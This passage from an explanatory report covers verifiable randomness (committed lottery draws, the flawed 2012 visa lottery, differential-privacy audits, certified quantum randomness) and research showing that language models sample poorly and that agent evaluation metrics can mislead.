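3. When applications close, the school gives each applicant a fixed position on a list and publishes a commitment to the list.
4. At a public event, somebody outside the school draws a second number with dice or numbered balls.
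5. The program combines the two numbers into a seed and computes the hundred winners.
6. The school opens its commitments. Anyone can now check that nothing has changed, recompute the seed and repeat the draw.

One way to combine the numbers is to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by N, the number of possible seeds:

seed = (school's number + public number) mod N

If the public number is evenly distributed, every seed is equally likely, whatever number the school committed to. If someone rigs the public draw without knowing the school's number, the seed is still random as long as the school chose its number at random. This protection is useful because physical draws can fail. Kroll and colleagues mention that a cheat could chill some of the balls and pick out the cold ones, and that the United States' 1969 draft lottery, which used birthdays, favoured some months over others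 even though nobody tampered with it.

The school also has to fix the list before it knows the seed, because otherwise it could put the niece in a winning position.

The school can still cheat in two ways. Once it sees the public number, it can compute the winners before anyone else and, if it dislikes the result, claim to have lost the opening key. If the rules then required a new draw, the niece's chance of a place would rise from 10% to 19%. Kroll and colleagues note that everyone would at least know the school had misbehaved, and an authority could punish it and assume the worst about the missing information. The school could also add invented applicants and give their places to whomever it liked. This is technically harder to prevent, and Kroll and colleagues point to secure voting systems for methods.

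Publishing the list would reveal who had applied. The school can instead publish a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which doesn't reveal the information behind it. Here it would prove that the committed program, run on the committed list and the seed, produces the announced winners.

The security agent could similarly commit to a new seed each evening and reveal it the next morning, so that its manager could check that the choice of server came from the seed. The intruder would learn nothing about the following night's choice, provided the agent never reused a seed.

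### The test that nobody ran on the visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues designed their procedure with the American visa lottery as their main example. In the lottery's annulled 2012 draw, a program chose winners roughly in the order they had applied, which shows how useful a very simple output test can be.

The lottery received almost 15 million applications between 5 October and 3 November 2010. For years, the State Department had successfully used a commercial statistics program to put applications in random order. In November 2010, managers in its consular technology office decided to replace it and asked a contractor to write a new program. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) explains that the managers wanted to bring all the lottery data into one system. They wrongly believed that the old, separate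 system let unqualified applicants get visas without proper security checks.

One company developed the new program, tested it and put it into use. The office's own independent verification team took no part. The officials responsible for visas learned of the change only after the draw had failed, and the contractor for the old program was still preparing to run it.

The developers of the new program checked that each region of the world had the right limit and that the program selected the right total number of people. The law restricted the number of visas for each region, but it also required a random order, and the developers did not test for that. The Inspector General also found that the program had selected several members of the same families, presumably because relatives often apply at about the same time.

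A tester could have found the fault in minutes by entering 1,000 invented applications in order, asking for 100 winners and looking at their numbers. The faulty program would have returned roughly the first 100. A sound program would return exactly the first 100 about once in 6 × 10<sup>139</sup> draws, so the tester would not have needed a second run or any statistical calculation.

The Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. After complaints, it closed the results website on 5 May, and on 13 May it announced that the results were invalid and that it would draw again from the same applications. A judge dismissed the first winners' lawsuit on 14 July, and the Department published the new results the next day. Most of those who had sued did not win again. The judge had responded to their accounts of hardship by saying that there were "19 million more stories, from other lottery participants"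 (*After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today*, The Christian Science Monitor). On appeal, the D.C. Circuit added that giving the visas to the first winners would be at least as unfair to the people who had won the second draw.

A commitment alone would not have caught this fault. With a published seed, outsiders could have repeated the draw and got the same list, confirming that the Department had used the program it had committed to. But the program ignored the seed, so any other seed would have produced the same list. To find this kind of fault, somebody has to read the code or run it with several seeds. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the committed program does what the law requires.

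### Too little noise

In the visa lottery, anyone who looked at the application dates could see the fault. Missing randomness is much harder to notice in a system that adds random noise to protect people's privacy, because less noise makes the results more accurate.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a system can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let A be any set of possible results. A randomised method M is differentially private if

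P(M(D) is in A) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in A) + δ

for all such datasets and results. A small ε means that the results look almost the same whether or not the person took part, and δ is a very small additional allowance. If ε is 0.21, for example, no result can be more than about 1.23 times as likely with her data as without it, apart from δ.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a program for which this claim had been made. The program trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and it came with a proof that ε was 0.21. Tramèr and colleagues considered its performance 30 times better than the state of the art.

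"Debugging Differential Privacy" reports a test of a training method that was claimed to be private. The researchers took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 ordinary images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. They guessed that a model had seen the altered image if its error on that image was below a fixed threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models that had seen it and 174 of those that had not. The first number is 28 times the second, but the privacy claim allowed a ratio of only about 1.23, which corresponds to a privacy parameter, ε, of about 0.21. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, ε had to be more than 2.79.

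The fault was in how the program calculated the noise. It processed the images in batches of 4,096 and averaged their errors, which divided each image's influence by 4,096. It capped each image's influence after this division but calculated the noise as though it had capped it before. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected the calculation, the models became much less accurate.

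The audit also avoided the problem of repeated testing. Tramèr and colleagues chose the altered image by trying 25 candidates and keeping the one for which their guesses worked best. They then threw away all the models from this trial and trained new ones, so a lucky result in the trial could not affect the final figures. They note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim. But if the guesses had failed, the audit would not have shown that the program was private, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible image.

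Even 1,000 training runs would be too expensive for a large model. In more recent methods, the auditor randomly chooses which of many test examples to add to a single training run, then tries to guess which ones were used. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines what these methods can prove. Like the earlier audit, they give only a lower bound on ε, and for some algorithms this bound seems to stay below the true value however many examples the auditor adds.

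Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, looked inside the programs instead. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one person, but replays the recorded outputs. Since both runs use the same noisy outputs, any difference in the steps that should depend only on those outputs means that private data has leaked into them. The tool also checks whether one person's data changes the input to each noise function by more than the maximum the programmer declared. That maximum determines how much noise the function adds.

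Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their method takes little computation and, unlike a test of the final output, shows the programmer where the mistake is. But it requires access to the code, and its simplest version relies on the noise functions working correctly. A second version tests those functions separately by drawing samples from each.

### Random bits from a computer that nobody trusts

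A customer who buys random numbers over the internet cannot inspect the seller's code or hardware. The seller might have computed all the numbers in advance from a seed and sold the seed to somebody else. A seller using an ordinary computer cannot prove otherwise, because a pseudorandom generator could have produced whatever numbers the customer receives.

Quantum physics offers ways around the problem. *Certified Randomness without Structure Against Shallow-Query Adversaries* (2026) describes one method, which uses two quantum devices that cannot communicate. If their answers are correlated in a way that no pair of prearranged answers could be, at least some of the answers must be random. But the customer has to be sure that the devices cannot communicate, which is difficult when both belong to the seller.

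*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a method that needs only one remote device. The experiment used a 56-qubit quantum computer made by Quantinuum and accessed over the internet.

1. The customer generates random quantum circuits, which are lists of instructions for the quantum computer, and sends them to the seller.
2. The seller has to run each circuit once and return the resulting string of 56 bits, taking no more than 2.2 seconds on average. Simulating one circuit took about 100 seconds on Frontier, at the time the world's most powerful supercomputer.
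3. The customer later uses supercomputers to check a random selection of the strings.

Each circuit makes some strings more likely than others, and only someone who has run or simulated the circuit knows which. The customer calculates how likely each selected string was for a perfect quantum computer, then combines these probabilities into a score:

score = 2<sup>56</sup> × average probability − 1

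A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, and strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0. The customer collected 30,010 strings and checked 1,522, which scored 0.32, above the required 0.3. The average response time was 2.15 seconds.

A dishonest seller could run some circuits on a quantum computer and simulate the rest, and the simulated strings need not contain any randomness. Liu and colleagues calculated that a seller with four times Frontier's computing power would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of passing with fewer than 1,297 strings from a quantum computer. On that basis, they certified 71,313 bits of entropy in the almost 1.7 million bits they received.

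The certificate assumes that nobody has a much faster way to fake a high score, that the seller uses only the strategies in the analysis, and that his computing power stays within the assumed limit. If he had six times Frontier's power instead of four, the certified amount at the same level of confidence would fall to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues say that these restrictions and the low output of about one bit per second are obstacles to immediate commercial use.

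*Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) calls the theoretical assumption behind this kind of protocol "novel" and "non-standard". *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that certificates based on claims of quantum supremacy cannot be trusted, because such claims often extrapolate from small circuits to large ones, and a dishonest seller could fake the small-circuit results. Part of this objection does not apply to the 2025 demonstration, since the customer computed the score for the full 56-qubit circuits. However, nobody has proved that faking the score quickly is impossible.

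Checking also takes a lot of computation. The team used four supercomputers, and the work grows exponentially with the number of qubits. *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (Das and Priyadarshi, 2026) proposes circuits with a hidden structure that would let the customer check each one in time proportional to the number of qubits. The proof assumes that the circuits reveal nothing about this structure, and a seller who discovered it could cheat with an ordinary computer.

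Even a valid certificate shows only that nobody could have predicted the bits before the quantum computer produced them, and the seller has seen them since. This is acceptable for a lottery that publishes its numbers immediately, but not for the security agent, because the seller would know which server the agent was going to inspect.

A later experiment, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by combining the seller's bits with the customer's own private source, which can be biased, as physical sources usually are. It used a newer Quantinuum computer and withheld the last instructions for each circuit until just before the measurement, which left a dishonest seller about 30 milliseconds to simulate the result. The final bits are close to perfectly random, and the seller does not know them.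 They also stay secure if somebody later invents a much faster simulation, because the assumptions about computing power have to hold only during the experiment. Pseudorandom bits cannot offer this protection, because a faster method of finding the seed would expose them whenever it was invented.

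## How well language models follow instructions to be random

A tester can check a language model for randomness fairly easily by sending it the same prompt a thousand times and counting the answers. Several research groups did this in 2026, and most models failed badly. Many gave nearly the same answer every time, even when the researchers had told them exactly which probabilities to use. This may seem odd, since language models already produce text by random draws.

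### Random words and random decisions

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it could write next, and an ordinary program draws one token according to those probabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. Over many requests, the answers will have those frequencies only if the model gives the token "A" a probability of 70%, and the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will.

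In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to choose between A and B with given percentages. They repeated the request 200 times, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the two percentages, it answered B every time. The instruction clearly affected which option the model picked, but it didn't make the answers vary. In another test, they asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1, which met the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the requirement for an equal split.

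Jang and colleagues also looked at the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If one token's score is higher than another's by a gap g, the odds in its favour are normally e<sup>g</sup> to 1. For the 70/30 instruction the gap was 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1 instead of 7 to 3. The gap was only 6.5 without the percentages in the prompt, so stating them had made the answer more certain.

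Most decisions also take more than one token. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which start with the same token, so the first draw settles nothing. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning already contains "I'll inspect server C", the answer is practically certain by the time the model gets to it. The probability of a decision is then

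P(decision) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(decision | reasoning)

where the sum covers every text that the model could write before answering. To choose A 70% of the time, a model has to produce reasoning that leads to A about 70% of the time. The random draws may give it different wording in every run, yet all of these texts can end in A. A security agent could therefore explain its choice in a new way every night and still always inspect the same server.

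### Favourite numbers

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of 200 calls. An observer's best guess would therefore be 42, and the choice has about 0.4 bits of min-entropy, compared with 6.6 bits for a fair choice among 100 numbers. Banning 42 did not help much, because the model then chose 37 in 52% of calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. Most of the paper's experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but five others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had favourites between 1 and 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

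Gu and colleagues ran goodness-of-fit tests on four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two of Google's Gemini models. They collected 1,024 separate answers for each of three distributions: the digits 0 to 9, the numbers between 0 and 1, and the normal distribution, or bell curve. All twelve combinations of model and distribution failed. The best result came from Gemini 3 Pro on the normal distribution, with a p-value of about 2 × 10<sup>−42</sup>.

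Some of these preferences depend on an option's position. When the options were "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models tended to choose "left" and "right", which were now near the middle of the list. A tester who tried only the first order might have concluded that the models favoured the word "up" itself.

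Language models' biases in random choice also affect ordinary work. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, placing the correct answer at A, B, C and D equally often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in only 4.5%, so a student could get more than half of the questions right by always answering C.

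The same six models also wrote descriptions of people in coats for an image generator, following stated proportions for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. All six models missed the targets. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green when the seven colours should have been equally common. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although a fifth of the people should have been Hispanic. Each description would have been acceptable on its own, so a developer checking them individually would have found nothing to correct.

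### A thousand numbers at once

Zhao and colleagues' main experiment tested 11 models on 15 distributions. The researchers asked each model for 1,000 numbers in one batch, within a single response, and also sent it 1,000 separate requests for one number each. A model passed the goodness-of-fit test for a distribution if the p-value was above 0.01.

In the batch version, the median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions, and the best model passed six. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed none and the other passed one. In total, the models passed one of 165 tests with separate requests, while a sound random generator would have passed about 163.

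The batch version is easier because a model can balance the numbers it has already written, for example by adding high ones after too many low ones. But this makes the numbers depend on one another, and these tests do not check for that. Gu and colleagues found batches that repeated the same values every ten numbers, like the security agent that goes round the servers in a fixed order. When they asked for one digit at a time and listed all the earlier digits in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a fairly even spread but tended to pick digits far from the previous one.

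Even the start of a batch can be predictable. Gu and colleagues compared many batches and found that the first and second numbers did not follow the requested distribution. So if the security agent wrote a new schedule every Monday, an intruder could have a better chance of succeeding by attacking on Mondays. This may not matter to someone who needs 1,000 varied inputs to test a program, since the inputs only have to cover the range in roughly the right proportions.

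Zhao and colleagues had two models write lists of up to 2,000 numbers. Beyond 1,000 numbers, the match with the normal distribution got steadily worse, whereas a proper random sample gets closer to its distribution as it grows.

### What a KS@N score means

UnpredictaBench (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has a wider range of problems, with 448 written and generated to cover 40 distributions. Some name the distribution, while others only describe a situation. In one, an engineer inspects six components, each with its own probability of failing, and the model has to give one possible number of failures. In other problems, the model has to give a possible output of a short random program or shuffle a list.

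The score is called KS@N, after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and works as follows:

1. The researchers send a problem to the model N times, as separate requests.
2. They use ordinary software to draw 10,000 answers from the correct distribution.
3. For every value x, they compare the share of answers at or below x in the two samples. The largest gap between these shares is the test statistic.
4. The model passes if the p-value for that gap is 0.0001 or more.

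KS@N is the percentage of problems that the model passes. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 100% | 88.62% | 51.86% | 32.64% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 89.03% | 42.46% | 23.90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 79.66% | 34.66% | 17.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.10% | 30.80% | 15.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76.66% | 8.73% | 4.70% |

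Abaskohi and colleagues take the perfect scores at N = 1 as confirmation that every model can produce at least one plausible value. But no number could have failed. If we rank one correct answer among the 10,000 reference answers, it is equally likely to land in any of 10,001 places. The most suspicious places are the first and the last, so an exact test cannot give a p-value below

2/10,001 ≈ 0.0002

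and the threshold is 0.0001. A model that gave the number of failed components as minus one million would pass. A single answer can at least reveal a broken hard limit, but KS@1 misses even that.

The test is lenient when it uses few answers. With ten answers, a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 66 percentage points. A model that always gave the median of the correct distribution would have a gap of at most 50 points, so it would pass every problem with a numerical answer even though its answers would be completely predictable. With 100 answers, the limit falls to about 22 points, so the same model would fail except where the correct distribution also gives most of its probability to one value. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop from 76.66% to 4.70% is what we would expect of a model that gives sensible answers but hardly varies them.

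Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B had the highest score at N = 100, 32.64%, while an ordinary random generator passed every problem. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than Qwen3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on a home computer. These scores are not comparable with Zhao and colleagues' pass rates. Their test uses 1,000 answers and a threshold of 0.01. It rejects a continuous distribution when the gap exceeds about 7 points, so it fails many samples that UnpredictaBench would accept.

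The shuffling problems are also easier than shuffling a whole list fairly, because the score depends only on which item comes first. A model would pass if it picked the first item fairly and left the others in their original order. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still passed none of these problems.

### English and Chinese

A model can be much more predictable in one language than in another. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both text and images in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They wrote 200 problems, half of them with a picture, in which the model had to choose at random among equivalent options. They gave each model every problem 50 times and ran the experiment in both English and Chinese.

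One measure is how much more often a model picks its most frequent option than it should, in percentage points. With four options and 50 attempts, a fair chooser would score about 7, because one option always comes out ahead by luck. On the problems with pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71 in English and 46 in Chinese, while GPT-5.1 scored 57 in both languages. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher in Chinese than in English, with 59 against 32 on the picture problems and 52 against 25 on the text problems.

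Neither language was better for all the models, so a developer cannot correct for the effect of language with a general rule. She has to test the agent in the language its users will use.

### Describing what they cannot sample

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. They tested it on five simple target distributions, such as a fair coin flip. When the model gave one answer per call, the total variation distance between its answers and the target averaged 0.52. The distance was 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities in one response and a separate program made the draws.

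This comparison makes the model look a little better than it is, because the instruction already contained the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. A second, harder experiment used a language model as a stand-in for people in surveys. Researchers who do this give the model a short description of a person, ask it a survey question, and repeat this for many invented people. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, with 100 invented people per question. The distance from the real answers averaged 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model to estimate what percentage of people gave each answer, without including the percentages in the prompt, the distance was 0.22.

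They also asked some questions 50 times for the same invented person. In 57% of cases, the model gave the same answer every time. The descriptions contained only race, sex, age, education, income and party. Real people who share all six still disagree with one another, even though each may answer consistently. If the model always gives the group's most typical answer, that disagreement disappears from the simulated survey.

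### Whether later training makes models more predictable

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow instructions, could easily reduce variety. If the people or programs scoring responses to a request for a random number rate 42 even slightly higher than 58, a model gets the highest average score by always answering 42. Because each answer is scored separately and no single 42 looks wrong, the repetition is never penalised.

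The best evidence that later training has this effect comes from Jang and colleagues, who compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the total variation distance between each model's outputs and five simple target distributions. After tuning, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5, although the tuned Llama was closer to the target than its base version on the 70/30 choice. The base models were not very reliable either, since all three did poorly on the two targets with five unequal options.

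Base models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so the researchers first showed them, but not the tuned models, three worked examples. The examples might have helped the base models vary their answers. A further experiment removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout. Jang and colleagues calculated how tuning had changed each of a model's internal numbers, then applied different amounts of that change to the base model. The more of the change they applied, the worse the model sampled. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of it, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with one and a quarter times as much. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive additional training on computer code did slightly better than the base model, so extra training as such was not the cause.

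Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the probabilities of single tokens. They asked two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, to pick a random digit without reasoning first. The base version gave every digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

In UnpredictaBench, instruction tuning appears to have lowered KS@100 for the three small models compared, although Abaskohi and colleagues write that it slightly improved the scores. They report a score of 11.31% for the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on the text and code problems, and a difference of 8.54 points between the base and tuned versions. If tuning had added those points, the tuned version would have scored almost 20%, but elsewhere the paper lists its score as 2.76%. The reported differences therefore appear to be the base score minus the tuned score.

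On that reading, tuning lowered the score from 11.31% to about 2.8% for Llama, from 16.58% to 13.31% for Qwen3.5-2B, and from 17.84% to 16.58% for Ministral 3B. The Ministral result is doubtful because the paper's separate scores for text and code imply 18.84% for the tuned version, which would be a small improvement.

There are still good reasons why the two studies might differ. Jang and colleagues gave the models the probabilities, so the models had very little to work out. Many UnpredictaBench problems require a model to infer the distribution from a story or a program, and tuning may help with that even if it makes the answers less varied. Abaskohi and colleagues also note that base models sometimes give values outside the possible range, and that tuned models do this less. KS@100 counts only passes, so unlike total variation distance, it does not show improvement when a model gets closer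 to the target but still fails.

The evidence that tuning harms sampling is strong for simple, stated probabilities and weaker for harder problems. It also comes from small models. Jang and colleagues could not find clean pairs of base and tuned versions among much larger models.

### Turning up the temperature

The easiest remedy to try is a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. If the gap between two tokens' scores is g and the temperature is T, the odds become

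e<sup>g/T</sup> to 1

GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 would give odds of 7 to 3 only at a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's maximum temperature is 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1. No temperature can produce a fair coin if there is any gap at all.

Temperature also affects every other token in the response. When Gu and colleagues raised it as high as 10, the models still failed the tests and often didn't put the answer in the required format.

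A moderate increase in temperature can help a model whose probabilities are already roughly right. Nemotron's average score on UnpredictaBench's text and code problems rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 34% at 1.0 and 40% at 1.2, then levelled off. But a designer has no reason to expect the temperature that scores best on one task to suit another.

### Getting the model to follow a procedure

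One way to make a 70/30 choice is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it is below 0.7, or B otherwise. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to do this in its reasoning. The numbers it picked for this task were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so they all led to A. The procedure was correct, but it needed a random number, and the model had no better way to pick one at random than to choose between A and B at random.

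In verbalized sampling, the model lists the possible answers with a probability for each. An ordinary program should then make the final choice, because a model that made the draw itself would probably keep giving its most common answer. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, verbalized sampling worked about as well as their own way of asking for the percentages, with a distance from the real answers of 0.23 compared with 0.22 for theirs. The remaining distance is the error in the model's estimate, which better random numbers cannot reduce. A designer who already knows the probabilities does not need the model to state them.

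Another method gives the model a random result and asks the model to accept or reject it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) calls this verbalized rejection sampling and tests it on coin flips with four models. Suppose the coin should land heads 70% of the time. A program tosses a fair coin and includes the result in the prompt. The model should accept every head and 3/7 of the tails, and the program tosses again after a rejection. Each toss then gives an accepted head with probability 1/2 and an accepted tail with probability 1/2 × 3/7 = 3/14. This is a ratio of 7 to 3, so 70% of the accepted results are heads.

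Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1's average error was about 20 percentage points when it produced the flips itself and 6 with this method. With 100 flips for each probability, even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 3 points. The method helps because the fair coin supplies much of the randomness. But the model still has to reject the right share of tails at random, and if it rejects all of them, the result is always heads. A designer who can supply a coin toss can just as easily supply a random number, and then the model doesn't have to choose anything.

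### Supplying the randomness from outside

Gu and colleagues tried putting a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. In one example, the number was 0.639 and the model had to choose among seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result down to 4 and chose purple, which was colour number 4 counting from zero.

Of the six sizes of Qwen3 model tested, the four largest, with 4 billion parameters or more, passed the goodness-of-fit test for the digits 0 to 9, and the three largest also passed for the normal distribution. All four had the same p-value on the digits, 0.23, presumably because they received the same random numbers and turned them into the same digits. Models given the same random numbers should produce the same digits, because the remaining task is only arithmetic.

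Models can also carry out a pseudorandom generator's calculations in their reasoning if they receive the code and a seed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model computed the correct digit 97.5% of the time. This takes far more computation than running the code, and it works only if the seed comes from outside, because when the models had to pick their own seeds, they also chose some more often than others.

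A language model may fail to produce random results even when it can write and run a program. Gu and colleagues gave several Gemini models a tool that ran Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's standard random function without setting a seed. Python normally takes a fresh seed from the operating system when none is set. In this sandbox, however, the results were the same in every run. Gu and colleagues suspect that the environment set a fixed seed each time it started, but did not confirm this.

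A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the code or with the output of any one run. As with Debian's keys, the fault became visible only when someone compared the output of several fresh starts. Everyday use might have hidden it, because a single long session that drew many numbers would have produced a varied sequence.

The researchers then told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably and its results improved, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes skipped that step. When many requests arrived at almost the same moment, some numbers still came up too often. The clock is also a poor seed for the security agent. If the clock counts microseconds and the intruder knows the second in which the agent chose, he has only a million seeds to try.

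Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a random number tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each request gets the next number in a sequence instead of repeating the first. The developer then has to test the tool only once, rather than rely on each model to write correct code every time.

### Training models to sample

Developers could also train models to vary their answers correctly. Jang and colleagues propose two methods, neither of which they tested. A developer could reward a model for matching the stated probabilities, or score a group of answers to the same prompt together, so that twenty answers of 42 would score lower than twenty different numbers. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to behave randomly, but they expect such training to be difficult with current language models.

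Such training would have to reward more than variety. A model given the highest reward for twenty different numbers might learn to avoid repeats, but twenty fair draws from 1 to 100 include at least one repeat about 87% of the time. Across separate requests, the model also cannot use one answer to balance another, so it has to give the right probabilities to its tokens or lines of reasoning every time.

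Most of the models in these experiments came out between 2024 and early 2026. Foster found the same weakness in newer ones, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, when they had no random number tool.

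## Evaluating agents whose correct behaviour varies between runs

An agent that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt, so testers often give it the same task several times. Researchers designed most measures for these tests around tasks like refunds, where two customers in the same position should get the same decision. But the security agent should inspect different servers on different nights, so some of these measures would give a correct agent a low score and a broken one a high score.

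### Succeeding once or every time

Two common measures have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but it succeeds in all eight (pass^8) only 43% of the time. Pass@k suits the research system, whose makers can check every proof and need only one correct one. Pass^k is better for an agent that acts without anyone checking. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97%, but it has only a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row correctly.

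The tester doesn't know p, so she has to estimate these figures from n attempts with c successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. The formula gives the right answer on average over many tests, but a single test is a poor guide when k is this close to n, because nine successes would have given an estimate of 20% and ten would have given 100%.

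Red Hat's guide *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) uses the name "pass@k" for a different test. A tester sends the same query eight times and requires the agent to call the right tool in, say, 85% of runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that picks the right tool only 75% of the time would pass this test 37% of the time, and one that picks it 90% of the time would fail 19% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such doubtful cases. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets this verdict, because its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, it passes.

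According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often report a success rate from a single run or omit the number of runs they used.

Comparing the two measures can also show how an agent fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In the category "C-stop", GPT-6 Astra had the same score on pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved each task either every time or never. In the category "B-divert", 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task in all three attempts.

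### When agreement between runs is a fault

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on web research and customer service tasks, running each task five times. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, it is

(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Other measures compare the types of action the agent took in different runs and their order. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. They also found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster.

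*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to choose action A half the time and action B the other half. Two runs of a perfect agent agree if both choose A or both choose B:

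½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

If an agent should choose between A and B at random with equal probability, two runs of a correct agent will agree 50% of the time on average, while a faulty agent that always chooses A will agree with itself 100% of the time. If a test's answer key lists A as the correct action, the correct agent also gets the lowest possible outcome consistency, 0, while the faulty agent gets 1. An agent that always chooses B also gets 1, because it fails every time. With four equally likely servers to inspect, the correct rate of agreement falls to 25%, while an agent that always inspects server 3 still gets 100%.

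A tester who compares only the names of the tools an agent uses can miss the variation between runs. The security agent might use a single tool called "inspect" and enter the name of a server each time. The correct agent and the faulty one would then both get a perfect score, and the tester would have to compare the inputs to tell them apart.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use, so they suggest that its developers leave out measures that conflict with its purpose. A correct agent then does not lose marks for varying its output. But if the security agent's tester leaves out consistency, she cannot use the remaining measures to detect that the agent has stopped varying its choice.

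They also measure "predictability", meaning whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A security agent needs this too. If it is 95% confident that it has inspected a server properly, it should be right 95% of the time. This calibration does not help the intruder guess which server the agent will inspect next.

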